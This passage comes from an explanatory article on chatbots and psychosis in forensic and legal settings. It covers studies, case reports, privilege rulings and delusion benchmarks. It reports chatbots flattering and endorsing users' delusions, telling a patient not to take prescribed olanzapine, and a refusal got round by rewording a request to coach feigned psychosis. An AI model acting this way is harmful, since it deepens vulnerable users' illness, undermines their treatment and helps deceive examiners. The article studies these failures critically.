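Hudon and Pagé acknowledge this in their limitations and call the findings on violence and public risk inconclusive. In the abstract they first submitted, under the title *Is AI centrality in delusional content associated with actual violence*, they wrote more firmly that centrality "was not independently associated" with significant increases in violence. In the published version, they wrote that it "appears to be not independently associated".

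The data don't support the word "independently", which normally means that researchers have allowed for other causes. Hudon and Pagé tried to adjust for insight, treatment, substance use and earlier violence. But only nine of the 29 judgments involved no violence, far too few to separate the effects of five factors, and their statistical model explained almost nothing.

The study also has no comparison group without AI delusions. It compares people whose delusions centred on AI with people whose delusions merely included it, so it does not show how either group differs from patients with other delusions. Wider figures for the review board allow only a rough comparison. About 80% of the 2023 cases that Myszak and colleagues examined involved assault charges, while Hudon and Pagé found violence in 69% of theirs. The measures differ, but these figures do not suggest that the AI cases were unusually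 violent.

Detention was more common in Hudon and Pagé's sample, at 15 of 29 judgments, than in the board's decisions overall. Official TAQ figures for 2022–23 show that 500 of the board's 1,977 decisions, about a quarter, were for detention. The board may have been more worried by delusions about AI, but a simpler explanation is that a judgment is most likely to describe a delusion in detail when the person still has it. The board has less reason to do so when someone has recovered and is ready for discharge.

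The coding is another source of uncertainty. The two authors coded the judgments and reviewed ambiguous ones twice, but did not measure how often they agreed. Because they read each judgment in full, they may have known whether the person had been violent before they decided whether AI was central to the delusion. Two of the cases they coded as not central also appear in their list of delusions in which AI controlled the person, although such control was one of their examples of centrality.

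Some of the totals also conflict. One table gives findings of significant public risk in 13 central and 9 other cases, while another gives 11 and 7. The number of people who refused or did not keep to treatment is 17 in one place and 13 in another. These discrepancies don't reverse any result, but in a sample of 29, reclassifying two or three judgments can change an odds ratio greatly.

### What the tribunals wrote

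When tribunals in the study kept someone in detention or imposed other restrictions after violence, they rarely gave the AI content of the delusion as a main reason. They cited persistent symptoms, poor insight, missed medication, drug use, earlier violence, impulsiveness and unstable living conditions. They mostly treated the AI beliefs as another expression of the illness, even when they were elaborate.

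Several people whose delusions centered on AI had not been violent. In those cases, the tribunals noted that the person was taking medication, understood the illness better, worked well with the treating team and had stable supervision.

This is a sensible way to answer the legal question. The board has to predict what a person will do, and a man who attacked someone because an AI told him to is less dangerous if medication has removed the delusion and he intends to keep taking it. The delusion's content can still matter. For instance, if a person believes a particular relative is the AI's agent, the board knows who may need protection.

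The written reasons are limited evidence of what influenced the tribunals. Hudon and Pagé say that tribunals "rarely" emphasised AI but do not give a count. A tribunal also writes its reasons to fit the legal test, usually with a clinical report in front of it, so its members could have been swayed by a frightening story about machines without mentioning AI. And if psychiatrists play down AI in their reports, the tribunal may be following them.

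### A device that knew when to turn off

Hudon and Pagé report their cases only in aggregate, but one public judgment fits their criteria closely. In the Quebec Court of Appeal's *St. Mary's Hospital Center c. R.C.* (2024), a Montreal hospital wanted to treat a 51-year-old man, R.C., against his will. He had suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen during a severe case of Covid-19 in 2021. He later began to hear voices, and doctors diagnosed late-onset schizophrenia. R.C. believed that organised crime had implanted an AI-equipped device in his body while he was in hospital.

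He used the belief to explain away evidence against it. When doctors pointed out that scans had found nothing, he answered that "the device knows to turn off in the scan". He had taken antipsychotic medication for three months in 2023, and the voices had stopped for two or three weeks. He told the court that the AI had gone quiet while it analysed him, then started talking again.

The first judge refused to authorise treatment. He accepted the diagnosis and thought R.C. was wrong about the device, but found him articulate and logical. R.C. also understood that antipsychotics help people with psychosis, and Quebec courts do not treat a patient as incapable merely because he rejects a diagnosis.

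The Court of Appeal disagreed. R.C. understood the benefits of the medication for other people but could not recognise that it had helped him, because his illness led him to a different explanation. The judges declared him incapable of consenting to the proposed treatment. They sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether he was categorically refusing it and, if so, what treatment to authorise.

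R.C.'s case was about capacity to consent, and nobody had to decide whether he threatened the public. But it suggests why poor insight and refusal of treatment were more common in the AI-central group. A man who thinks a device is producing the voices he hears will naturally want a surgeon instead of a psychiatrist. He would have reasoned the same way about an ordinary radio transmitter, because a delusion about any technology can explain the symptoms.

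### AI in the delusion, or a chatbot in the conversation

R.C.'s AI was imaginary, and many of the 29 judgments seem to describe something similar. In 14, the person believed AI was persecuting them, for example through surveillance, torture or an implanted device. In 12, they believed it controlled their thoughts, behaviour or life, and in eight they claimed to have created or mastered AI. A case could fall into more than one category. Six involved an AI that gave commands. Some of those commands might have come from a real chatbot, but they could equally have been hallucinated voices. None of the categories covers a chatbot that discussed the person's delusion with them or agreed with it.

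People can have delusions about a technology they have never used. Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, begin their history with James Tilly Matthews, who believed an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases, according to his doctor's 1810 report. They also cite patients who had delusions about the internet but had never used it. In a recent American study, 104 of the 201 patients with delusions had at least one about technology. As AI becomes more familiar, it will probably appear in more delusions, whether or not chatbots make anyone ill.

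The study's selection rule therefore does not match the concern about chatbots. It would include a man who has never used a chatbot but believes that an AI controls his thoughts, while leaving out a man whose chatbot has agreed for months that his neighbours are poisoning him, unless AI also appeared in the delusion. Yet the chatbot may have worsened the second man's illness. Hudon's article for a general audience, *Reports of 'AI psychosis' are emerging*, does warn that generative AI may unintentionally reinforce delusions in vulnerable people.

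The difference also changes what a court can examine. If AI is only a theme of the delusion, the evidence is the patient's account and what others saw him do, and the remedy is treatment. If a real chatbot was involved, there may also be a chat log, and a review board can ask whether the patient will resume the conversations after discharge.

Suppose R.C. had asked a chatbot about his scans, and it had replied that a sufficiently advanced device might well be able to hide from them. His delusion would have the same content, and Hudon and Pagé would code it the same way. But his doctors would know that something outside him was giving him reasons to reject treatment every evening. A board considering his discharge could treat chatbot use much as it treats alcohol, as a risk to monitor or restrict. The board would need evidence that the conversations had affected his illness, because the conditions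 it sets must be no more restrictive than necessary.

A woman's use of an actual chatbot came up at a Quebec hearing in September 2025, according to the Montreal Gazette's *Quebec mother accused of abandoning child, 3, in a field* (2025). The judge had just found the 34-year-old not criminally responsible for abandoning her three-year-old daughter in a field near a highway, and was hearing evidence on whether to release her or detain her in hospital with unescorted leave. Her father testified that she had been talking to ChatGPT, that he thought this could be debilitating for someone with a mental health problem, and that she needed "a real friend".

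The father did not say that she had delusions about AI, and the newspaper's account includes no messages from the conversations and no psychiatric opinion on them. He mentioned the conversations while the court was deciding how much freedom she could safely have, but his main point was that he believed she could manage her illness outside hospital as long as she took her medication. The tribunals in the study also stressed this point.

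## What experts can and cannot say about reinforced delusions

Experts in cases like Chail's have had to assess what happens when a real chatbot agrees with a deluded person, which the Quebec judgments cannot show. With a full chat log, an expert can usually show that a chatbot agreed with a delusion, and sometimes that the delusion grew after the replies. Research so far gives much less support to the claim that, without the chatbot, the person would have stayed well or committed no crime.

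### The proposed feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory of how a chatbot could strengthen a delusion. Folie à deux is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are shutting him out, and tells a sycophantic chatbot, which answers that his suspicion makes sense. He gives the answer too much weight because it is fluent, sounds impartial and confirms what he already thought. His next message states the suspicion more firmly and adds new evidence. The chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation, so a longer record of suspicion makes another suspicious reply more likely. Meanwhile, he spends less time with people who might disagree.

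Dohnany's group expects people with psychosis to be especially vulnerable. Studies have found that they tend to reach confident conclusions from very little evidence, and many are isolated. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could also carry a suspicion from one day to the next.

To illustrate the loop, Dohnány and colleagues simulated conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. Each conversation ran for ten messages and began with the user wondering whether coworkers had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The researchers combined five user profiles, which varied in their paranoid beliefs, with six styles of chatbot reply, and ran each of the 30 pairings ten times. Another copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. A more paranoid chatbot message predicted a more paranoid user message next, with a coefficient of 0.365.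 The coefficient from user to chatbot was larger, at 0.524.

No human took part in the simulation, and the model playing the user had instructions to express paranoid beliefs. The result shows that two language models can push each other towards paranoia, but not that a real person would respond the same way. The larger coefficient for the user's influence suggests that the chatbot followed at least as much as it led. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say that nobody knows how common such loops are, although two of them had seen similar patterns in their own patients.

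### Four patients

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional, Ms A, who had no history of psychosis or mania. She had depression and anxiety, took a stimulant for ADHD, and had just had a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. The chatbot replied that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible.

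Ms A kept pressing the chatbot through another sleepless night and told it to use "magical realism energy". It listed her brother's "digital footprints", said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

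After reading her chat logs, Pierre and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had clearly helped the delusion form. The logs support this, since ChatGPT supplied details and reassurance. But the original idea was hers, and she had also taken a stimulant, slept too little and, by her own account, long been prone to magical thinking.

She relapsed three months later. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had slept badly while travelling. She was still using ChatGPT heavily, but it now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Her delusions about her brother returned largely without the chatbot's encouragement. That makes it harder to argue that the encouragement was essential to the first episode, although that episode may have left her with a belief that needed less support.

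*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large amount of magic mushrooms, with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept for about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

His transcript shows that when he asked GPT-4o whether he had created a parallel universe, it told him he was "not lost in delusion" and "might be a prototype for what's next". When he asked about mania, it replied that manic people usually lack insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". It told him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. He cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the drug.

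Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. His recovery doesn't show which was responsible, because he stopped taking drugs, started sleeping and lost access to ChatGPT at about the same time. There is much stronger evidence that ChatGPT influenced his refusal of treatment, since the log contains the advice and he gave it as a reason for refusing.

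A similar problem arose with a 19-year-old whose chatbot, "Noah", encouraged him to skip his medication. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) say that he already had psychosis when he began spending most evenings with the chatbot, so it is unlikely to have started the illness. His doctors switched him to long-acting injections, and his delusions weakened over about three months. This kind of influence could matter at sentencing, because English judges consider whether an offender was to blame for not taking his medication. An offender would seem less blameworthy if a chatbot had repeatedly told him to stop.

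*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes the case that is hardest to explain without the chatbot. A student in his twenties began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then for advice on personal matters. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and had not used drugs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

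This case rules out some of the usual alternative explanations, but not all. Bipolar disorder often first appears in early adulthood, frequently without warning, and finishing a thesis can involve stress and late nights. Early mania could also have led him to use ChatGPT more. His good health seven months later fits either explanation, because people with bipolar disorder are often well between episodes.

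Even if ChatGPT did set off his illness, the word "cause" would need explaining in court. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* describes how psychosis often begins when a trigger, such as a strong drug, a break-up or a bereavement, acts on an existing vulnerability. A chatbot could be such a trigger. But the person might have become ill a month later anyway for some other reason, and a psychiatrist can rarely rule that out.

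### What 28 hospital patients add

Case reports favour unusual patients, so Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched a whole hospital system's records. They covered 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. Among those with a psychotic disorder, 73 had relevant mentions of AI in their notes. The researchers divided them into three groups:

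| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis (28) | AI in the delusion, no recorded chatbot use (28) | Unremarkable chatbot use (17) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 8 (29%) | 3 (18%) |
| Earlier outpatient treatment | 24 (86%) | 22 (79%) | 16 (94%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 22 (79%) | 14 (82%) |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |

The 61% figure means that 17 of the 28 patients were having their first episode of psychosis, not that a chatbot had made them ill. At least 13 of those 17 had already received outpatient psychiatric care, since only four of the 28 had no history of it.

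The researchers classed 18 of the 28 cases as "amplifier" cases, in which the chatbot worsened existing symptoms. Only three were "catalyst" cases, in which it brought on new symptoms in someone who had been healthy. In six, AI had become the object of the delusion, and one case fitted no category. None was a "coauthor" case, in which user and chatbot develop a harmful story together over many messages. This category is the closest to the feedback loop, but doctors' notes are a poor source for identifying it because they seldom record a conversation message by message.

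The high share of first episodes may reflect real vulnerability early in an illness, as Bergson and colleagues suggest. It could also reflect what doctors ask about and record. A psychiatrist meeting a newly psychotic 25-year-old looks hard for an explanation and may ask about ChatGPT, but has less reason to ask someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years. The grouping also relied on clinicians' notes, with no chat logs to check them against. The researchers say the study cannot establish cause.

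The Danish records study also relied on doctors' notes. Aarhus University says chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, some of them through suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* quotes Østergaard as calling these cases "the tip of the iceberg", because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots.

There is even less data on criminal defendants. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, summarising a New York Times survey, mentions a forensic psychiatrist who had seen chatbot-intensified delusions in two of about 30 people assessed over violent felonies. These figures come from one clinician's caseload, so they cannot give a reliable rate.

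### Where psychiatrists disagree

John Torous, who treats psychosis at a Harvard teaching hospital, expected a wave of patients when he began reading about AI psychosis, but it never came, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). The Vanderbilt study found about one case for every 7,700 mental health patients, so a single clinic could easily see very few. Pierre's group thinks some of the alarm may be a moral panic, but that chatbots might also induce delusions in people with no clear predisposition.

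*Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in the journal of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, states more firmly that "AI-fueled delusional spirals" have led to tragedies such as Soelberg's killing of his mother. It cites a newspaper investigation for this claim. It recommends a "zero trust" approach to regulation that would require companies to show that their products are safe before releasing them widely.

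The editorial's position on regulation could be right even if ChatGPT made little difference to Soelberg, because a regulator can reasonably act on a suspected danger before anyone has proved it. An expert witness, however, has to say what probably happened to one person, and a newspaper's account of Soelberg's chats is not enough evidence for that.

### How to read a chat log

No professional body appears to have published a standard method for assessing a defendant's chatbot use. The American Psychiatric Association's *Psych News Special Report*, a podcast episode, covers warning signs and the first response to a patient in trouble. Dohnány's group wrote questions for clinicians that are easier to adapt, covering how often the person uses a chatbot, whether he has customised it, whether it has confirmed beliefs that other people doubted, and whether it has told him to do anything.

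A forensic evaluator also has to check the answers, preferably against the full log. Extracts can mislead, as Soelberg's choice of what to film shows. The evaluator also needs the model version and any custom instructions, saved memories and deleted conversations that investigators can recover. Shah and Morrin had a long transcript but could not rule out that their patient had asked for enthusiastic replies in a separate chat. This matters because a user who tells a chatbot to treat him as a prophet bears more responsibility for its flattery than one who asks an ordinary question and is flattered anyway.

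The next step is to date the first delusional statement and compare it with the start of heavy use. Suppose a woman uses a chatbot for half an hour a day until March. On 3 March she writes that her neighbours are filming her, and a week later she is chatting for eight hours a day. The belief came before the heavy use and may have caused it. If the eight-hour days had begun in January and she had not mentioned the neighbours until March, the chatbot would be a more plausible cause. But people can hold a belief for months before they type it, so the evaluator should also interview relatives and read earlier emails and medical notes.

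Experts need to trace where each part of a delusion came from. For example, a woman may have told a chatbot that her neighbours were filming her, and the chatbot may have suggested that they were working for her ex-husband. If she later attacks him, that suggestion matters much more than many vague expressions of sympathy. A list of who first mentioned each person, motive and threat would be more useful to a court than a count of the chatbot's agreeable replies.

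Moments of reality testing, when the user asks whether a belief is true, deserve particular attention. Chail asked whether he was delusional, and Soelberg asked for a clinical evaluation. What the user did next matters as much as the chatbot's answer. If a user dropped the idea for a week after the chatbot disagreed, its replies could evidently influence him. If he explained the disagreement away within minutes, as people with firm delusions often do, the chatbot's earlier agreement may not have mattered much either.

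The evaluator should look just as carefully for other causes. Blood and urine tests can detect some drugs if someone takes the samples soon enough. Prescription records will show stimulants and any antipsychotics that the person stopped collecting. The chat log can provide evidence of lost sleep, because messages at all hours for six nights show that the user was awake, although gaps do not show that he slept. Old medical records and interviews with relatives may reveal an earlier episode that nobody recognised at the time.

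An expert could fairly testify that a belief appeared on a particular date, that the chatbot agreed with it 40 times, and that the user became more certain over the following weeks. If the user repeated the chatbot's reasons and no other change explains the timing, the expert might add that the replies probably contributed. Jankowski was similarly cautious in Whittemore's case. Testifying that the killing would not have happened without the chatbot would go too far.

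Experts also lack a comparison group. Many people presumably receive similar flattery and stay well, but hardly anyone has studied their logs. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. The study may show which patterns accompany a crisis, but it would also need to include people without mental illness to show how much a pattern raises the risk.

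### Coaching and feigned psychosis

A chatbot can also help a healthy defendant feign mental illness. *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering* (2025) tested this in February 2024 with ChatGPT 3.5, which is now long out of date. The researchers asked it 15 questions about psychosis, malingering and the insanity defence, five times each, and three forensic psychiatrists rated every answer. Of the 225 ratings, 80% were "accurate", 14% "partially accurate" and 6% "inaccurate".

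ChatGPT's answers included details that people who fake mental illness carelessly tend to get wrong, such as that hallucinated voices are usually intermittent and that people can often resist their commands. It was worse at imitating a whole illness. Asked to play a patient with disordered speech, it wrote that words trip over each other "like dancers with too many partners", which is far too neat and self-aware for such a patient. It refused to write a dialogue for a defendant who was openly faking, but wrote one when the researchers reworded the request as a psychiatric interview for a legal inquiry.

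The study did not test whether anyone coached by ChatGPT could deceive an examiner. Current models would probably give better coaching, but a defendant would still have to keep up a consistent performance through hours of examination by a psychiatrist. His story would also have to match evidence he may not have seen, such as security footage or a witness's account of his behaviour that morning. *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering* notes that coaching could backfire by making any inconsistencies more obvious.

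Messages from before the offence are harder to fake than symptoms described after an arrest. Screenshots are easy to forge, though, so an evaluator should prefer the company's own records. A defendant could have spent months writing deluded messages to prepare a defence, but he would also have had to fool his family and colleagues. It is more likely that a defendant who really is ill will overstate the chatbot's role to look less blameworthy.

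Asking a chatbot about symptoms does not prove that a defendant is faking them. Shah and Morrin's patient asked ChatGPT what mania was while he was manic. The timing and wording of the questions can help to distinguish illness from faking. A patient might naturally ask, "Why do the doctors think I'm manic?" But a defendant who asks which hallucinations psychiatrists find convincing, two days before his assessment, will have difficulty explaining why he wanted to know.

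### Drugs, shared delusions and brainwashing

Lawyers have no settled category for a chatbot that distorts someone's thinking, so they are likely to borrow one, most obviously from cases where a person took a drug without knowing what it would do. In English law, that comparison would give a defendant limited help. In *R v Kingston* (1994), the House of Lords held that a man whom a blackmailer had apparently drugged could still be guilty, because an intention formed under the influence of a drug is still an intention.

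*R v Hardie* (1985) is more promising for a defendant. Hardie had taken Valium to calm himself and then started a fire. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because people generally think of Valium as a sedative, so he was not necessarily reckless to take it. A chatbot user could similarly argue that he had no reason to expect a writing assistant to disturb his mind. That argument answers a charge of recklessness but would not help someone who intended to kill. Chatbots also differ from drugs scientifically, because a chatbot's words have to persuade the user, while a drug affects the brain whether or not the person believes in it and can often be measured in a laboratory.

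The comparison with folie à deux fits the conversations better, but it may not help the defence. In the traditional account, one person has the original delusion and a more suggestible companion adopts it. Separation often helps the companion, but the first person still needs treatment. In most of the clinical cases, the user had the original idea and the chatbot went along with it, so taking the chatbot away would remove the encouragement but not the illness. Dohnány's group also stresses that it does not claim chatbots hold beliefs.

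Palaniyappan and Krishnadas found the idea of a shared delusion useful in treatment. The team discussed the young man's relationship with Noah and the harm its advice had done, instead of arguing about whether Noah was right. In court, though, a shared delusion is not a separate defence, so the defendant still has to meet the ordinary insanity test.

A third comparison is with a human manipulator, such as the leader of a cult. Courts have been wary of this argument too. In 1976 an American jury heard psychiatrists explain how kidnappers had broken down the will of the heiress Patricia Hearst, and still convicted her of bank robbery. Hearst's captors had locked her in a closet and threatened her. A chatbot user, by contrast, can close the app, although a lonely and psychotic user may not feel able to. The comparison is more useful at sentencing, where the chatbot's lack of motive would matter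 little because its effect on a vulnerable defendant could be the same.

### Will a court hear the expert?

American federal courts and many state courts, including Florida's, follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to screen expert evidence. The judge considers whether researchers have tested the theory and published it for review, how often the method gives wrong answers, what standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The side calling the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets the requirements. Some states rely mainly on general acceptance instead.

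In England, experts may give opinions on matters outside ordinary experience if they have the right expertise and a sufficiently reliable basis for their opinions. Judges can consider the quality of the data, how safely the expert has reasoned from it and the range of opinion in the field. In *R v Turner* (1975), the Court of Appeal held that jurors did not need a psychiatrist to explain how a man without a mental illness might react to his girlfriend's infidelity. By the same reasoning, an English court would probably not let an expert explain how a chatbot's flattery affects a mentally healthy user.

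Under either system, a psychiatrist should have little trouble using a chat log to support a diagnosis of psychosis, because the log records what the defendant believed, as a diary or letter would. The opinion that chatbots can reinforce delusions has some published support, including the case reports and tests of chatbots. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* summarises a study in which ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to prompts that suggested psychosis.

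The opinion most open to challenge is that a particular chatbot caused a particular person's psychosis. *Daubert* was about whether a drug had caused birth defects, and in such cases American courts ask first whether the product can cause the harm, then whether it caused the plaintiff's. No validated method exists for answering the second question about chatbots. The two Vanderbilt raters agreed on the chatbot's role in 83% of cases, but agreement does not show that they were right, and Bergson's group says that nobody has clinically validated its rating system. An expert who diagnosed "AI psychosis" would also face the objection that it is not a recognised disorder.

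No reported ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether an expert may testify that a chatbot reinforced a delusion. The psychiatrists in Chail's case gave their opinions at a sentencing hearing without a jury, and no challenge to the admissibility of Jankowski's evidence in Maine has been reported. A court may first decide the question in a civil suit, such as those over the Greenwich deaths, because the estates must prove causation and OpenAI has a strong incentive to challenge their experts.

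### Who can see the conversations

American investigators can obtain a suspect's chats from his devices or, with a warrant, from the company. Defence lawyers cannot get a warrant, but their client can usually download his own conversations or consent to their release. The federal Stored Communications Act generally stops a company from giving the contents of someone's messages to private parties without consent, which makes it harder for a defence expert to obtain another person's chats.

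Chatbot conversations from before an offence are rarely legally confidential. American federal courts recognise a privilege for patients' conversations with therapists, but it covers only licensed professionals, so calling ChatGPT his therapist would not have helped Dadig. English law has no special privilege even for human therapists. Many users may not realise that their chats are unprotected. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* reports that chatbots from Character AI and Meta have told users that their chats were confidential, and that Altman acknowledged in July 2025 that ChatGPT conversations had no such legal protection.

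Chats after an investigation begins raise a different problem, because the suspect may be using them to prepare his defence. Bradley Heppner, the target of a federal securities fraud investigation, used Anthropic's Claude to analyse his legal position after he received a grand jury subpoena. His lawyers had not told him to do this. HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026) reports that FBI agents found about 31 documents recording the exchanges when they searched his home.

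In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's exchanges with the chatbot Claude. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Regulatory Oversight, a legal blog, explains that the exchanges met none of these requirements. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defendant's Own AI Legal Research Isn't Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026) quotes the ruling: "Because Claude is not an attorney, that alone disposes of Heppner's claim of privilege." The documents also did not count as work product, the protection for material prepared for litigation.

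The ruling does not cover every use of a chatbot in a criminal defence. According to Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel*, Rakoff suggested that Claude might in other circumstances count as a lawyer's agent, as an accountant or interpreter sometimes does. A defendant whose lawyer had told him to use it would therefore have a better argument for privilege. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that another court reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case from the same month. Neither decision binds courts elsewhere in the country.

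The practical danger for psychiatric evidence is that a defendant awaiting assessment asks a chatbot about insanity and prosecutors later read the conversation. This could expose a defendant who is faking, but it could also damage the case of one who is really ill and asks, out of fear, what the psychiatrist will want to hear. Defence lawyers would be wise to warn clients about this before the first interview.

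Outside researchers usually cannot see the full chat log, even when the parties have it. A ruling of 3 December 2026 may be an exception. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge has ordered the shooter's exchanges with ChatGPT to be made public. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, gives the release date as 8 December. The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of tactical advice and instructions for making weapons. Psychiatrists unconnected to the case could then check the lawyers' claims against the messages.

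## What the cases imply for the design of chatbots

Psychiatrists can rarely prove that a chatbot caused a psychosis, but a company can change a risky product without that proof. The cases point to four failures: chatbots agreed with delusions, played a romantic partner who approved of a user's mission, accepted a user's false claim to be writing a book, and may have lost some safeguards as conversations grew long. Every remedy so far has drawbacks for some users.

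### Agreeing with a delusion

Training on human ratings encourages sycophancy, which makes replies like those Soelberg filmed more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened an existing check on sycophancy. The company had not specifically tested for sycophancy before the release.

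Making chatbots truthful may not be enough to stop them from reinforcing false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The user could become confident of a false belief even if the chatbot made only true statements, because it could select the ones that supported his belief. For example, it might tell a man who suspects his neighbours of spying that hidden cameras are cheap and that their window faces his, but not that millions of people live opposite a window. Warning the simulated user about sycophancy did not solve the problem either. The study had no human participants, so it shows that such spirals are possible but does not measure how often they happen.

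Researchers often test chatbots by sending them messages from an invented user. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted conversations with 12 user messages each. The user starts lonely or curious, develops a delusion and finally proposes to act on it. Each of the eight stories has an explicit version, in which the user states the belief and the plan openly, and an implicit version, in which the user hides them behind ordinary-sounding requests. Another model scored the replies from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for agreeing with it or elaborating on it.

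Eight leading models of 2025 averaged 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best (lowest) score at 0.26, followed by GPT-5 at 0.42, while GPT-4o scored 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34. The models suggested professional or social support in only 37% of the replies where the researchers looked for it. They did significantly worse on the implicit scripts, and six of the eight got the worst possible score on one of them. They were also less likely to suggest help when the story involved harm to other people than when it involved suicide, which is worrying for crime prevention.

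The scripts were short, and the invented user never reacted to the replies. Researchers have tried to make later tests more realistic. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave 15 models a 30-message script in which the user gradually moves from odd experiences into psychosis. *AI Psychosis* (2026) based simulated users on real people's Reddit posts and let these simulated users respond to the chatbot. In Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues' *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two co-authors with doctoral training in clinical psychology checked whether the simulated messages expressed the intended distress and delusions.

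*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used 589 stretches of conversation from the real chat logs of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm. Each model received the log up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed behaviours such as endorsing a delusion.

| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Delusional content | Romantic or other relationship talk | Helping with harm |
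| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original replies in the logs | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Under 1% |

The original replies look especially bad partly because Moore and colleagues picked passages where the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, yet it did much better when it answered the same messages again. It is therefore fairer to compare the models' test replies, in which delusional content was about 70% lower for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-4o. Progress has not been steady, since the older GPT-4 Turbo produced delusional content in 32.3% of replies, well below GPT-4o's rate. Larger models did not always do better either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 64.1%, higher than that of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

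OpenAI's main remedy was to retrain its models with advice from more than 170 clinicians. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the August version. OpenAI wrote both the test and the definition of good behaviour, but the results for GPT-5.4 in DelusionEval also suggest a real improvement. Neither test shows that fewer users became ill, and Moore and colleagues warn that a good score does not make a model clinically safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

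A chatbot that challenges its users too readily would harm some of them. A woman whose former partner really is following her needs practical help, and suggesting that she is paranoid could put her in danger. Psychiatrists usually try to take a patient's fear seriously without endorsing the belief behind it. In OpenAI's sample conversation, a user thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The chatbot answers that no outside force can do this, acknowledges the fear and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. But the clinicians who rated such replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so developers have no settled standard for training chatbots.

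Avoiding delusion reinforcement does not require constant refusals. In DelusionEval, 88.1% of replies were neither refusals nor disclaimers.

### How many users show signs of psychosis?

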